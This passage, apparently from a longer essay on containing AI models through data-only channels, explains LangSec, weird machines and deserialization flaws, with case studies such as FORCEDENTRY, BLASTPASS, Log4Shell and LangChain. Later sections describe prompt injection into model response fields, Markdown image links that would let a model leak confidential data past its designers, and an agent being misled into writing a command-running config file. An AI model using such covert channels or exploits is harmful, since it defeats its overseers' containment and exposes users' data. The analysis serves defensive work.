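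Five of the ten involved valid input. One photograph, when set as the wallpaper on some Android phones, made them restart repeatedly. It contained a pixel whose colour values caused an overflow when the phone calculated its brightness, and the phone loaded the wallpaper again after each restart. A 17-year-old flaw in Windows affected the software that looks up internet names. The software stored the length of a record as a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 65,535, but a valid compressed record could be longer. The software then copied the record into a space that was too small.

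In another case, valid input led a program to build inconsistent data. The last two cases were differentials. Apple's iOS used at least four parsers for the format in which apps list their permissions, and an app could hide permissions from one parser and have them granted through another. The other differential involved a human reader. After someone signed a PDF, a later reader could see text different from what the signer saw, with a signature that was still valid.

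Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common each cause is, but the five with valid input show that validating everything is not enough. If L2 is the set of messages that the format permits and L3 the set that the code handles correctly, the dangerous messages are those in L2 \ L3, which the format permits but the code gets wrong. A strict checker for L2 lets all of them through. Ali and colleagues recommend narrowing the format or repairing the code until no such messages remain, and say that developers need better tools to find them. For the heating record, the third premise concerns these messages.

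Some talks give a much larger figure. Wallach, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, told a LangSec workshop that hand-written parsers in C or C++ are "(allegedly)" the source of 80% of CVEs. A keynote abstract in the programme of an earlier workshop (LangSec, 2021) attributes the number to a DARPA funding announcement, where it referred to "input validation failures" in general. *DARPA SafeDocs* (Bratus, 2021) calls it an estimate by DARPA and MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, and gives no method. Input validation failures include much more than faults in hand-written parsers, so the claim about parsers is hearsay.

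The question is hard to settle from the catalogue. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) audited the labels that classify 15,556 known flaws by type. Only 461 flaws had the label "improper input validation", and none of those labels exactly matched the evidence. For cross-site scripting, a much more specific type, 89% of the labels matched exactly.

After reading the reports on all 47 vulnerabilities that received a CVE number in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016, Momot and colleagues estimated that LangSec's rules would have prevented 35 of them, or 74.5%. They attributed 13 of these to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. Most of the other 12 vulnerabilities concerned cryptography or the timing of parallel tasks. The researchers were advocates of LangSec, and OpenSSL does an unusual amount of parsing, so the share may be lower elsewhere. *Solving the memory safety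 problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives the better-known figure of roughly 70% for critical systems such as Chrome and Windows, but that figure covers memory-safety flaws, many of which have nothing to do with parsers.

Programs that read simple formats can still have security flaws. Regular expressions are the standard notation for regular languages, the lowest level of the hierarchy. *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines* (2026) surveyed 22 programs that match text against such expressions and found 156 CVEs from 2005 to 2025 in 15 of them. About half were memory errors, and another 17% concerned inputs that make the program run for an extremely long time. Poll explains that this can happen when a carelessly written expression offers two equivalent ways to match each letter. A text of n letters then has 2^n possible matches, and some programs try them one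 after another, which can take a billion attempts for a text of 30 letters.

### Bugs, features and simpler formats

LangSec's main limit is that it addresses only faulty parsers. Poll, who otherwise recommends the approach, points out that it does not address injected commands, which exploit a feature rather than a bug. Even a flawless recogniser for heating records would accept a note that a database later runs as a command, because the note is valid text within the length limit.

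LangSec's founders draw the boundary differently. Momot and colleagues count SQL injection as a kind of shotgun parsing because the application never defined what valid text was and left the database as the only validator. Sassaman and colleagues describe Dejector, a 2005 tool that uses a list of known good queries to derive a small grammar permitting only queries with the same structure. If a note adds a command to the query, the structure changes and Dejector rejects it.

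This works only for someone who knows that a database will read the note. The heating format's designers may not know every program that will handle it later, and they can't forbid apostrophes just because SQL uses them to mark the end of a text. Grammar checks on queries also bring back the problem of differentials. Sassaman and colleagues criticise several similar tools for using a general SQL grammar instead of the database's own. Dejector used PostgreSQL's, which tied it to one revision of one parser. So Poll's distinction is more useful for containment. LangSec can support the second and third premises, but the fourth depends on where the data goes afterwards.

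LangSec addresses both problems by making formats simpler, so parsers have less to get wrong and attackers have fewer features to exploit. As *LANGSEC explained in a few slogans* puts it, "The power that is not there cannot be hijacked." Momot and colleagues prefer formats that a regular expression can validate completely. Where nesting is necessary, they want the validity of each part to depend only on the structure that contains it.

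Practitioners have objected that this avoids the real work. Security Boulevard's *Thread on network input parsers* (2019) compares it to doctors studying only easily cured diseases. Its example is DNS, the system that looks up internet names. A DNS message can replace a repeated name with a pointer to its first appearance, and two pointers that lead to each other can trap a parser in an endless loop. DNS is too widespread to replace, so parsers have to handle it safely. DARPA's SafeDocs programme responded to problems like this by looking for simpler, safe subsets of existing formats.

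The objection is weaker for a new data-only channel, because its designers can choose any format. *CBCL* (2026) presents a language for messages between AI agents that was designed from the start to LangSec limits, although agents can extend the language while they run. The heating record could use an even simpler format of five digits, with one for the mode, two for the temperature and two for the hours. Such a message would have no field names that could be repeated, no brackets that could be nested and no length field that could be wrong.

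There are only 100,000 five-digit strings, of which 2,600 are valid, so engineers could send every string to both the checker and the boiler's parser and compare the resulting values. A theorem about grammars would not replace this test, which would catch, for example, a parser that reads numbers beginning with zero as base eight and fails on 08. Engineers could not test every possible free-text note this way, so the tenants' explanations would have to go somewhere else.

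## How can data with no instructions in it perform computation?

The third premise is that no permitted message can drive the reader out of its intended states. If a long note corrupts the heating controller's memory, the controller usually keeps running, but on damaged values. Whoever sends the next message may then be able to make it do things its designers never planned. Dartmouth College's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term for this, "weird machine", to a 2009 talk. The speaker described advanced attacks as finding an unplanned machine inside a program and programming it through carefully chosen input. Researchers used the term loosely until 2017, when the security researcher Dullien formally defined it in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

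### The intended machine and its imitation

Dullien starts with the machine a programmer intends to build, which consists of a set of states and a rule for what each input does in each state. His example is a server that stores secrets. Each message to it contains a password and a secret, both 32-bit numbers. If no stored pair has that password, the server stores the new pair. If a stored pair does, the server replies with that pair's secret and deletes the pair. It replies with an error if either number is zero, or if the password is new and it already holds 5,000 pairs. Each possible collection of stored pairs is one state of the intended machine.

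Nobody can buy such a machine, so the programmer writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer behave like the intended machine. Dullien calls this program an emulator. He needs this idea to define a bug, because a program can only be faulty in comparison with what a correct version would have done.

The computer has far more states than the machine it imitates. Dullien sorts them into three groups that don't overlap:

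- A *sane* state represents a state of the intended machine.
- A *transitory* state occurs on the way from one sane state to the next. It always leads to the intended result, whatever input arrives. The server passes through one when it has written a new password to memory but not yet the secret that belongs to it.
- A *weird* state is any other state. It has no meaning in terms of the intended machine.

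This division can be very uneven, as in the heating controller. Suppose it stores the mode, the temperature and the hours in one byte each. Three bytes have 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations, but only 2,600 of them are permitted settings. Any combination with a temperature of 200 degrees, for example, is not permitted.

A computer can enter a weird state because of a programming mistake, a hardware fault that changes a bit, or damage to the stored copy of the program. The program may keep responding to messages with the same steps as before, but those steps now operate on values they weren't designed to handle. Dullien calls the resulting computing device a weird machine. Its instructions are the incoming messages, since each one triggers one of the program's own operations.

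The program that reads the data already contains all the code, and the sender uses the data to choose which parts of it run, in what order and on which values. Marking memory as non-executable doesn't prevent this, because the processor never runs anything the sender wrote.

Dullien describes an exploit as a program that runs on a weird machine and breaks one of the intended machine's security properties. The attacker first brings the reader into a suitable sane state, then moves it into a weird one and sends the messages that make up the program. This can be laborious because nobody designed the weird machine's instructions to be useful, and the attacker has to work out from the reader's code what each one does.

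### One wrong bit, two outcomes

The server's security property is that an attacker who doesn't know a password can do no better than guess. Dullien makes this exact with a game. The attacker commits to a strategy, which may involve chance, and the defender picks a password and a secret at random. The attacker sends some number of messages, n_setup, to prepare the server. The defender then stores the pair, and the attacker sends n_exploit more messages. If s is the defender's secret, the server is secure when

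P(s appears in the server's output) ≤ (n_setup + n_exploit) / 2^32.

An attacker who sends 1,000 messages should therefore have a chance of at most one in 4.3 million.

Dullien then makes the attacker unrealistically powerful. After the defender has stored the pair, the attacker may stop the server once, at any point, flip any single bit in its memory and let it continue. The only exceptions are the seven cells that serve as the processor's registers. A program that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones.

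He wrote two versions of the server. The first keeps its pairs in a flat array, a row of fixed places in memory, and searches it from the start every time. The second, meant to be faster, uses two linked lists, one for entries in use and one for free entries. Each entry has three cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next entry.

The attacker can break the linked-list version. The flipped bit changes one stored address so that it points one cell too far. The server then reads the memory out of step, mistaking one of the attacker's own secrets for a password and the defender's password for an address. When the server deletes this imaginary entry, it updates the list as usual, which overwrites the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number as the password and receives the secret. In Dullien's example, this takes nine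 messages from the attacker, all of which would be valid on an undamaged server.

The flat array resists the same attacker. Dullien lists five things that a flipped bit can do to it. Three lead to another sane state, for example by changing a stored password. An attacker who knew the old password could have made the same change with ordinary messages, and one who didn't know it doesn't know the new one either. The other two lead to weird states, in which two entries share a password or a secret has become zero. Even then, an attacker without the flip could obtain anything the server gives out by sending at most 10,000 additional messages. That is enough to fill up to 4,999 places with dummy pairs, to reach a particular cell, and then empty them again. The flip therefore helps the attacker no more than 10,000 additional guesses would, and those have about a one in 430,000 chance of finding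 a password.

Both versions of the server imitate the same intended machine and accept the same messages. The flat array stores only passwords and secrets, so a wrong bit only turns one number into another of the same kind. The linked list also stores addresses, and a wrong address changes how the server interprets the neighbouring cells. The attacker can then use the server's ordinary reads and writes as instructions. A checker that examined only the messages could not tell the safe server from the unsafe one.

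The server also follows its normal paths through the code throughout the attack. Many defences try to stop attackers from diverting a program to the wrong piece of code, but Dullien points out that even a perfect one would not have helped here. He thinks attackers divert programs mainly for convenience, because they can then program the processor, whose instructions are documented, instead of an awkward weird machine.

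### Must the reader enter a weird state?

*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) offers an alternative to Dullien's definition, objecting that the intended machine exists mostly in a programmer's head. It starts from a program in a high-level language and its translation into a lower-level one. An attack on the translated program is an exploit if it produces behaviour that no surrounding program in the high-level language could have produced.

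The rival definition covers a kind of failure that Dullien's misses. Suppose a bug switches the boiler from frost protection to comfort whenever the hours change. Both settings are sane, so the controller never enters a weird state, but the intended machine has no such transition. The rival definition also covers SQL injection, where the database works as designed.

Paykin and colleagues' definition of an exploit has a gap. It excludes an attack that makes a program print a password stored in its code, because another program could legitimately have printed the same text. Dullien's approach would count this attack as an exploit if keeping the password secret was one of the security properties.

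For a data-only channel, it makes sense to interpret the third premise broadly, to mean that the program reading the data should stay in its intended states and move between them only in the intended ways.

### A computer made of drawing commands

In 2021 the research group Citizen Lab captured FORCEDENTRY, an attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone that worked without the victim touching anything. It came from NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, analysed the attack.

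The activist's phone received what looked like a GIF. Apple's software guessed the file's type from its contents rather than its name and opened it as a PDF. The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the 1990s for compressing black-and-white scans. JBIG2 has no scripting. An image is a series of drawing commands that the decoder carries out in a single pass. To save space, the format stores the shape of a letter once, and the decoder copies it across the page. The decoder can then correct each copy by combining its pixels with a stored pattern, using the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR.

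The decoder contained an ordinary memory error. It added up the number of shapes in a variable too small for the total, so it reserved too little memory, and the excess data overwrote the record of the page's size. This put the decoder in what Dullien calls a weird state, in which it treated the page as enormously tall and drawing commands could reach memory unrelated to the picture.

The logical operations for correcting letters now worked on any bits within reach. AND and XOR are enough to build a NAND gate, and NAND gates are enough to build every other logic circuit. The attackers used more than 70,000 commands to build a small computer, with registers to hold numbers and circuits to add and compare 64-bit values. It searched the phone's memory and did the arithmetic that the next stage of the attack needed. Attacks on web browsers usually use a script for this, but JBIG2 can't run scripts,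 so the attackers built a substitute from the format's own features.

Beer and Groß slightly overstate the result when they call it computationally equivalent to JavaScript, although slower. Commands that run once, from first to last, form a circuit, which can do only a fixed amount of work. But the attackers could make the file as long as they liked, so this limit didn't hinder them.

Apple fixed the memory error in September 2021. It also reduced the number of image formats this part of the message software would open and moved GIF decoding into a more tightly isolated process.

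### An attack that needed no computer

Two years later, another NSO attack, which Citizen Lab called BLASTPASS, reached iPhones through a picture in a message. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Beer describes expecting a second FORCEDENTRY. The picture was in WebP, a newer format that can also apply a series of transformations to pixels, so Beer wrote a program to find out which of these features the attackers had used, and found that they had used almost none. The compressed image was only 1,052 bytes, nearly all of which served to trigger one memory error.

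WebP's decoder built its decompression tables before checking whether they were valid, a case of shotgun parsing. A malformed table made the decoder write only one 32-bit value past the end of the reserved memory, and the attackers had hardly any choice over that value. The decoder then detected the problem and stopped reading the image, but it had already corrupted its memory.

The attackers made up for this by preparing the phone's memory. The rest of the 5.5-megabyte file was metadata, in a field where cameras store technical details. Reading it made the phone reserve memory nearly half a million times, in a pattern that placed something useful to the attackers exactly where the stray value would land. The metadata contained many records with repeated names, which can also make two JSON parsers read different temperatures from the same data. Beer recommends that Apple limit the size of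 this field or reject repeated names in it.

FORCEDENTRY needed a computer because it had to work out where things were in the phone's memory. The BLASTPASS file already contained the correct addresses for the particular phone, probably because a separate attack had revealed them. Its senders could then rely on established techniques, some of which seem to have been in use for years.

Beer concludes that BLASTPASS did not need a "novel weird machine", meaning a general computer assembled from a file format. By Dullien's broader definition, it still had a weird machine, since the phone's normal operations ran on a damaged state and did what the attackers wanted. Most attackers have no reason to build a general computer, so they can still exploit a format that lacks the parts for one.

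*The DNG Weird Machine* (Sevens, 2026), a conference talk, analyses a third attack, which was used against Samsung phones between late 2024 and early 2025. It arrived over WhatsApp as a picture in DNG, a format for unprocessed photographs. According to Google Project Zero (2025), the file had a JPEG's name and contained thousands of opcodes, short codes for operations to perform on the picture. As in the other two attacks, the phone opened a more complicated format than the file's name suggested.

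Experts often underestimate what an attacker can do with such flaws. Dullien cites errors in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache, and random bit flips in memory chips. In each case, many specialists believed that attackers could not exploit the flaw until someone showed otherwise. He explains this by comparing a flaw to the machine language of a computer that nobody has programmed before. Calling the flaw harmless means claiming that no harmful program exists in that language, which is very hard to prove.

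When Project Zero reported flaws in Android's media decoders, manufacturers and security specialists still questioned whether anyone could exploit them. In response, Project Zero built a complete attack on Google's Pixel 9 phone that needed no action from the user (Google Project Zero, 2026).

### Programs hidden in tables

The phone attacks all depended on a memory error. Two research projects made data perform computation without one, using parts of program files that most people think of as metadata.

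A program file on Linux contains metadata as well as code. The loader, which prepares a program to run, uses some of this metadata as a list of entries specifying what values to write to which addresses. *“Weird Machines” in ELF*, by Shapiro, Bratus and Smith, presents Cobbler, a tool that turns programs in a minimal programming language into such entries. Cobbler needs only 3 of the 37 types of entry in the standard. Every entry is well formed, and the loader performs the computation through its normal process of writing values to addresses.

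 The attacker must be able to change the program file, but not its code.

In *Exploiting the hard-working DWARF*, Oakley and Bratus did something similar with exception-handling tables. When a C++ program runs into an error, these tables describe how to restore the processor to an earlier state. A full table would be larger than the program itself, so compilers compress it into instructions for a small interpreter that comes with the program. By altering only these tables, they made a harmless program open a command shell when an error occurred. They also found that an antivirus product detected known malware in a file's code section but missed the same bytes in the exception-handling section.

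The loader and the interpreter both follow their rules, and whether they enter a weird state depends on what their designers intended. Shapiro and colleagues doubt that the loader's developers expected it to perform general computation. To learn what a data format can do, a designer therefore has to look at the operations its reader offers, even if the reader has no bugs.

### Why Turing-completeness is the wrong test

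Research on weird machines often ends by showing that some unlikely system is Turing-complete. This is a striking result but a poor measure of danger. Shapiro and colleagues mention that the cards of the game Magic: The Gathering can drive a Turing-complete machine, but a card game doesn't put any computer at risk. They also warn against assuming that a Turing-complete attack is more dangerous in practice than one with the power of a finite automaton. If the weaker attack gives the attacker full control of the system, the extra power is irrelevant. BLASTPASS and Heartbleed both did serious damage without general-purpose computation.

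Dullien's definition avoids the problem because it depends on whether the attacker can break a security property. Paykin and colleagues also consider how easily attackers can write their programs. Following an earlier proposal, they ask whether an attack can be built from smaller, well-understood parts. If it can, attackers can reuse the parts instead of crafting every attack by hand, as NSO seems to have done.

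In *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) unintentionally give a good example of how little the label "Turing-complete" explains. They built two programs on OpenSSL, the encryption library that had the Heartbleed flaw. One rechecks the strength of a connection's encryption whenever it may have changed. The other differs only in that it checks once, so it can be tricked into sending confidential data over a weakened connection. Collins and colleagues argue that both are Turing-complete and conclude that this "alone says nothing about correctness".

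The argument for Turing-completeness is weak. A Turing machine needs unlimited memory, but the memory Collins and colleagues point to in the second program is a small record attached to each connection, and it mainly holds a yes-or-no flag. They admit that their theorems are proof sketches, which name a component for each ability a computer needs but do not build a universal machine from those components. They describe this as standard practice in the field. Oakley and Bratus likewise call their tables Turing-complete "by inspection", because the interpreter has arithmetic and conditional jumps.

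Other results have firmer support. Cobbler is a working compiler, and FORCEDENTRY ran on real phones. Dullien's proof for the flat array falls in between. He assumes that the undamaged server is secure, and he states two lemmas without proof, saying that readers can easily verify them from the code. One lemma lists the five things a flipped bit can do, but it doesn't separately mention a flip in an empty place, which would create a new entry. This looks harmless, because the attacker could have stored an equivalent entry with an ordinary message, but it shows how easy it is to miss a case even in a program of about 45 lines.

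### How much room does a heating record leave?

An attack of this kind needs a reader with a flaw or unexpectedly powerful operations, and enough freedom in the input to exploit either. A heating record without its note offers little freedom because it carries only about 11 bits. The BLASTPASS image was 5.5 megabytes, and sending that much data at one record a day would take more than 10,000 years. Even if each record could stand for one of FORCEDENTRY's drawing commands, sending 70,000 of them would take about 190 years.

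However, those attacks had to get past the defences of a modern phone, so their size is a poor guide to how small an attack can be. Dullien argues that the complexity needed for exploitation is "much lower than commonly appreciated", and offers his server as evidence. Its messages are only 64 bits long, and the nine that break the linked-list version total 576 bits. The heating channel could carry that much in 51 days, and a single 200-character note could hold more than twice as much.

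The comparison is limited because Dullien assumes the attacker can flip a bit, whereas the sender of heating records would have to find a valid record, or a series of them, that damages the controller's memory. With 2,600 possible records and a simple controller, such a record or series may not exist.

Engineers can check this if the controller stores nothing except its current setting. They would test each of the 2,600 starting settings with each of the 2,600 records, confirming each time that the controller's memory then holds exactly the new setting. A computer can run these 6.76 million tests on a simulated controller. They would also catch a bug that causes an unintended move between two valid settings.

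This quickly becomes impossible when the controller stores past records. If it keeps the last seven to calculate a weekly average, it has about 8 × 10^23 possible histories. Its state may also include things that nobody thinks of as state, such as a log that slowly fills up. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds since the last restart overflows after about 50 days, and no test that begins with a restart would show what happens next.

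The controller's builders therefore have as much influence over the third premise as the format's designers do. They can copy the three values into three fixed places, as in Dullien's flat array, and avoid storing addresses or lengths that a fault could turn into something useful to an attacker. They can also restart the controller before each record, so that an attacker can't build up a weird state over several weeks. Neither precaution helps much if the same controller also processes the tenants' notes.

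## When does loading data run code by design?

The fourth premise is that the program reading the data does not turn permitted data into commands. A database can do this with a tenant's note even when it is working correctly. Many common programs also violate this premise, some while loading a message, before they have checked any of its values.

### How a record becomes an object

Programs in languages such as Python, Java and PHP keep much of their information in objects. An object has values and a type, also called a class. The type comes with methods, which are pieces of code that work on those values. In the heating software, an object of type "Setting" might hold a mode, a temperature and a number of hours, and have a method that sends them to the boiler.

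Objects exist only in a program's memory, so a program that wants to store or send one has to write it out as text or bytes first. Deserialization is the reverse process, in which a program rebuilds its objects from that data. An ordinary JSON parser can return only plain values, such as text, numbers and lists. Many programming languages also have a format of their own that can restore objects of almost any type. Loading one of these usually works as follows:

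1. The loader reads the name of a type from the data.
2. It finds the program's code for that type, and fetches the code from disk if the program hasn't used it yet.
3. It creates an object of that type and fills it with values from the data.
4. It runs any method the type has for restoring itself, such as one that reopens a database connection.
5. It hands the finished object to the rest of the program.

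The data contains only names and values, but whoever writes it chooses which of the program's existing methods run, and on what. Suppose the heating software also has a type for temporary files, with a method that deletes the file once the program has finished with the object. A record could name this type instead of "Setting" and give the name of an important file. The software would then delete that file, using a method whose programmer never expected a file name from outside.

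Attackers usually need more than one method to do serious damage. PHP Dictionary's *Insecure Deserialization* describes how they chain methods, starting with one that runs automatically when the program restores an object, discards it or converts it to text. Security researchers call this a gadget chain. Whether a useful chain exists depends on the code in the application and its libraries, so two programs that read the same format can face very different risks. Unlike the phone exploits that corrupted memory, a gadget chain can work without any memory error.

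Programmers often check an object's type only after loading it, which is too late. In the PHP Manual's *unserialize* entry, the first example loads a visitor's data from a database and then tests whether the result is an array, PHP's type for lists and tables. By that time, the loader has created any objects in the data and run their restoring methods. Rejecting the result can run more code, because the program then discards the objects. In the heating example, rejecting the result would delete the file. The manual's example is safe only if nobody else can change the database's contents.

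### A web request that became a function call

Three serious flaws that became public between December 2025 and November 2026 show how such data gets into real systems. The most severe was in React, a widely used library for building web pages. React lets code in a visitor's browser call a function on the website's server by sending a web request, which React translates into a function call.

On November 29, 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported that a specially made request could run code on the server. React (2025) published a fix and a warning on December 3 and rated the flaw 10.0, the highest possible severity. The sender didn't need to log in. A site could be vulnerable even if its developers had written no functions for browsers to call, as long as it supported React Server Components, the feature for running parts of a page on the server. CERT-EU's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React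 Server Components* (2025), an advisory from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, attributes the flaw to unsafe deserialization of the contents of web requests.

React turns requests into function calls by design, so banning this behaviour would have removed the feature. New versions of the affected packages fixed the flaw, and frameworks that included those packages, such as Next.js, also needed updates. Several hosting companies added temporary protections, but the React team told developers not to depend on them. On December 11, React (2025) announced further flaws in the same packages, which could expose a site's source code or make the site unavailable. The versions that fixed the original flaw still contained these flaws, so developers had to update again.

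### A reserved key in a model's answer

The LangChain flaw is the closest of the three to a data-only channel, because the dangerous data could come from a language model. LangChain is a framework for building applications and agents on such models. When it saves one of its objects, it writes a record with a reserved key, a field name that makes the loader rebuild an object. Ordinary data can also contain this key, so the saving functions should have marked such data as harmless. They didn't, so the loader treated it as a real LangChain object. NVD added the flaw on December 23, 2025.

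OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), a copy of the full advisory, rates the severity at 9.3. It says the most common attack route was through response fields that hold additional details about a model's answer. An attacker could influence these fields through prompt injection, and some LangChain functions saved and reloaded them while passing the answer to the user.

The injected record could make the loader read secrets, such as passwords for other services, from its computer's settings. It could also make the loader create objects with values the attacker chose, and creating some of these objects would open network connections or change files. LangChain already restricted loading to types from its own packages.

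The fix made the saving functions mark ordinary data that contains the reserved key. It also shortened the loader's default list of permitted types and blocked its access to secrets unless a developer allows it. Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, says the general danger is that a platform "accidentally treats attacker-shaped data as trusted structure".

An application could be vulnerable even if it loaded only data it had saved itself, because an outsider's text was already in the data when the application saved it. Developers often treat data saved by their own application as safe because no outsider has touched the file.

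A strict schema would have helped. The heating record has four fixed fields, so it has no place for a reserved key. If a model wrote the key's name in the note, a JSON parser would return it as text, and the loader would not treat it as a field name. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), applications are unlikely to be exposed to a related LangChain flaw from May 2026 if they first check requests against a fixed schema, for example by reducing the user's input to plain text. This is good evidence for data-only channels, but it covers only the fields that are checked. Developers who validate a model's answer may forget to check the additional details that the framework stores with it.

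### Two halves of a session file

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. These sites can keep data about a visitor, such as the contents of a shopping basket, in a "session", which PHP saves to a file by default. When the visitor requests another page, PHP loads the file and rebuilds the session from it.

The flaw, which researchers named phpAfterShell, arises when PHP updates a session. Intruder's *CVE-2026-126714* (2026) reproduces the PHP developers' explanation that PHP wrote the new session over the old one without clearing the file first. If something interrupted the writing, the file could start with part of the new session and end with data left over from the old one. PHP's format states the length of each text before the text, so a join in the wrong place can make the loader misjudge where a text ends. It may then read part of an ordinary text as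 a description of an object.

An attacker who can influence the session's contents and interrupt the writing at the right moment may therefore be able to inject objects. These can run code if the application contains a suitable gadget chain. Bar (2026), in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*, notes that not every application has one, and knew of no attacks as of November 19, the day PHP's developers released the fix. The vulnerability is still rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Sites that can't update immediately can turn off file upload tracking, which is the main way for a stranger to influence a session.

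PHP had released emergency fixes a month earlier. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one of the flaws they fixed as memory corruption, which is a different problem. The November release also fixed a flaw closer to phpAfterShell, in which PHP saved a session in one format and loaded it in another, a parser differential that ends in deserialization. Constantin's *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (2026) reports that in October the PHP Foundation left this flaw for a routine release because it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings.

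In all three cases, a programming mistake let untrusted data reach a feature, and the feature caused the damage. The designers did not want strangers to run code. If LangChain's loader had been able to return only text and numbers, the missing mark would have caused an odd value at worst. A PHP loader with the same limit would have produced a garbled shopping basket. Dullien's flat array similarly withstood a wrong bit because it stored only plain values.

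### Model files that run programs

Machine learning has the same problem. A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training, so people who download one tend to think of the file as data. For years, most developers distributed these files in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter that comes with Python, which carries them out to rebuild the saved objects. The interpreter can look up a function by name and call it, because some objects need a function to restore them. But the file's author can name a function that has nothing to do with the model. Python's manual warns people to load pickle files only from sources they trust, because a malicious one can run any code during loading. This can happen even if the user never uses the model.

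Safetensors is a format designed to avoid this. Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public collection of AI models, released it in 2022. A safetensors file has three parts:

- a number that gives the length of the header
- the header, a JSON text that lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of weights
- the weights themselves, as raw numbers

A loader only has to copy the numbers into tables, and it never looks up a type or calls a function that the file names. It can also check the header by arithmetic. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of 4-byte numbers must take up exactly 4,000,000 bytes, so the loader can reject a file that gives the table any other size.

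The designers also dealt with some of the weaknesses that LangSec researchers warn about. The format doesn't allow repeated names in the header, or gaps between the tables where someone could hide other content. In 2023 the security company Trail of Bits audited safetensors and found no flaw that let a file run code. It also found that missing checks let someone build a file that was valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed this.

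The change to safer formats is incomplete. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Old files remain in use, and pickle can save types of object that safetensors cannot.

PyTorch, the software that most researchers use to build models, can read pickle files with a restricted loader that accepts only the types and functions that weights normally need. This loader became the default in early 2025. Kellas and colleagues found that 15% of the popular pickle models would not load under such a restriction, so their users have to switch it off or give up the model. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers also disclosed that in versions before 2.6, a malicious file could run code through the restricted loader, which they had recommended as the safe choice.

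Even a safetensors file may come with other files that can run code. Some models need Python programs from the same download, and Hugging Face's software runs them if the user allows it. The format makes the weights safe to load, but the user still has to decide whether to trust the programs.

### Text that makes a reader act

Deserialization is only one of the features that turn data into action. Others work on ordinary text, which most schemas allow somewhere.

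The best-known case is Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java library Log4j that became public in December 2021. Programs use Log4j to record events, such as failed logins. If a message contained a certain kind of expression, Log4j looked up a value and inserted it, and some lookups could load code from another computer. An attacker therefore only had to get a program to record text containing such an expression, and programs routinely record names and search terms that strangers type in. The flaw was rated 10.0 out of 10 for severity. Log4j's developers first restricted the lookups and then removed them from log messages.

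With a vulnerable version of Log4j, logging a heating record that the checker had rejected could have been more dangerous than sending a valid one to the boiler.

Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, can leak information without running any code on the user's computer. A Markdown text can include an image by giving its web address, and many chat applications fetch the image as soon as they display the text. The request reveals to the image server's owner that someone has opened the message. It can also carry other information, because a web address can contain almost any short text. If a model has access to confidential information, it can put this in the address, and the application will send it to the server's owner. This gives the model a way to send data over the internet that its designers may not have noticed. Applications can prevent this by showing images only from approved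 servers or by showing Markdown as plain text.

Some programs treat a text field as an expression to evaluate, commonly because the field holds a template. A template for a letter to tenants might contain a placeholder that the software replaces with each tenant's name. More powerful template languages also allow conditions, loops and function calls. LangChain supports one of these, Jinja2, and according to OSV, Jinja2 templates can run arbitrary Python code. The December 2025 fix blocks them by default when LangChain loads saved objects. Model files can contain such templates too, since many chat models come with one that formats the conversation for the model. The library llama-cpp-python, which runs models on personal computers, had a flaw that let a template in a downloaded model run code. Since a fix in 2024, the library has evaluated these templates in a restricted environment.

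Settings files can also name commands directly. JavaScript packages usually include a JSON file with the package's name, version and the other packages it needs. The same file can list commands to run during installation, and the standard installation tool has traditionally run them automatically. A JSON parser reads such a command only as text, and the command becomes dangerous only when the installation tool passes it to the operating system.

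This is a practical concern for coding agents because they routinely write settings files. The code editor Cursor reads a JSON file that lists programs for its AI agent to use, and starts those programs. In 2025 Cursor's developers fixed a flaw that let the agent create this file without asking the user. An attacker who misled the agent through prompt injection could use the flaw to run a command on the user's computer, even though the agent had only written a JSON file.

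### Is this just misuse of data formats?

Supporters of data-only channels can reply that these cases involve misused formats and are not evidence against data in general, and they are partly right. Pickle is a list of instructions for an interpreter, so a rule that permits only non-executable formats should exclude it. PHP's developers warn against using PHP's own format for untrusted input. An ordinary JSON parser cannot create an object with methods, and these cases give no reason to think that reading a number from a JSON record is dangerous.

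A rule that permits JSON and forbids pickle would not have prevented the LangChain flaw. LangChain's records can be valid JSON, and the dangerous step came after parsing, when the loader interpreted a field name as a request for an object. JavaScript packages also store their installation commands in valid JSON. Checking that a message is JSON doesn't show what every later program will do with it.

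Those programs also change. Log4j's developers added the lookup behind Log4Shell in 2013, while developing a new major version. A company that upgraded the library could therefore start interpreting its log messages as expressions without changing the messages or their format. Designers who approve a data-only channel would have to review it whenever someone updates a program that reads from it or connects a new one.

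Calling the flaw "misuse" also does more to assign blame than to contain the model. If LangChain misused its own format, its developers were responsible for the flaw, but the attacker still got the secrets. The reply works best when one organization controls every program that receives the records, because that organization can forbid the misuse. It doesn't help against a user who wants to turn the model's data back into code.

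### Plain values or a list of permitted types?

Programmers who have to load untrusted data can choose a loader that returns only plain values, or one that creates objects but only of permitted types. With plain values, the sender can choose the values but cannot name a type, so the programmer's own code decides which objects to create. The heating software would read the text "economy" and the numbers 19 and 8, check them, and create a Setting itself.

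Paragon Initiative Enterprises, a PHP security company, says that decoding JSON carries no risk of remote code execution but can still let an attacker overload a server. PHP stores a record's fields in a table that is normally very fast to search. An attacker can choose field names that all land in the same part of the table, which makes it extremely slow. Limiting message size reduces this risk, and a heating record with four fixed field names avoids it if the checker rejects all other names before building the table.

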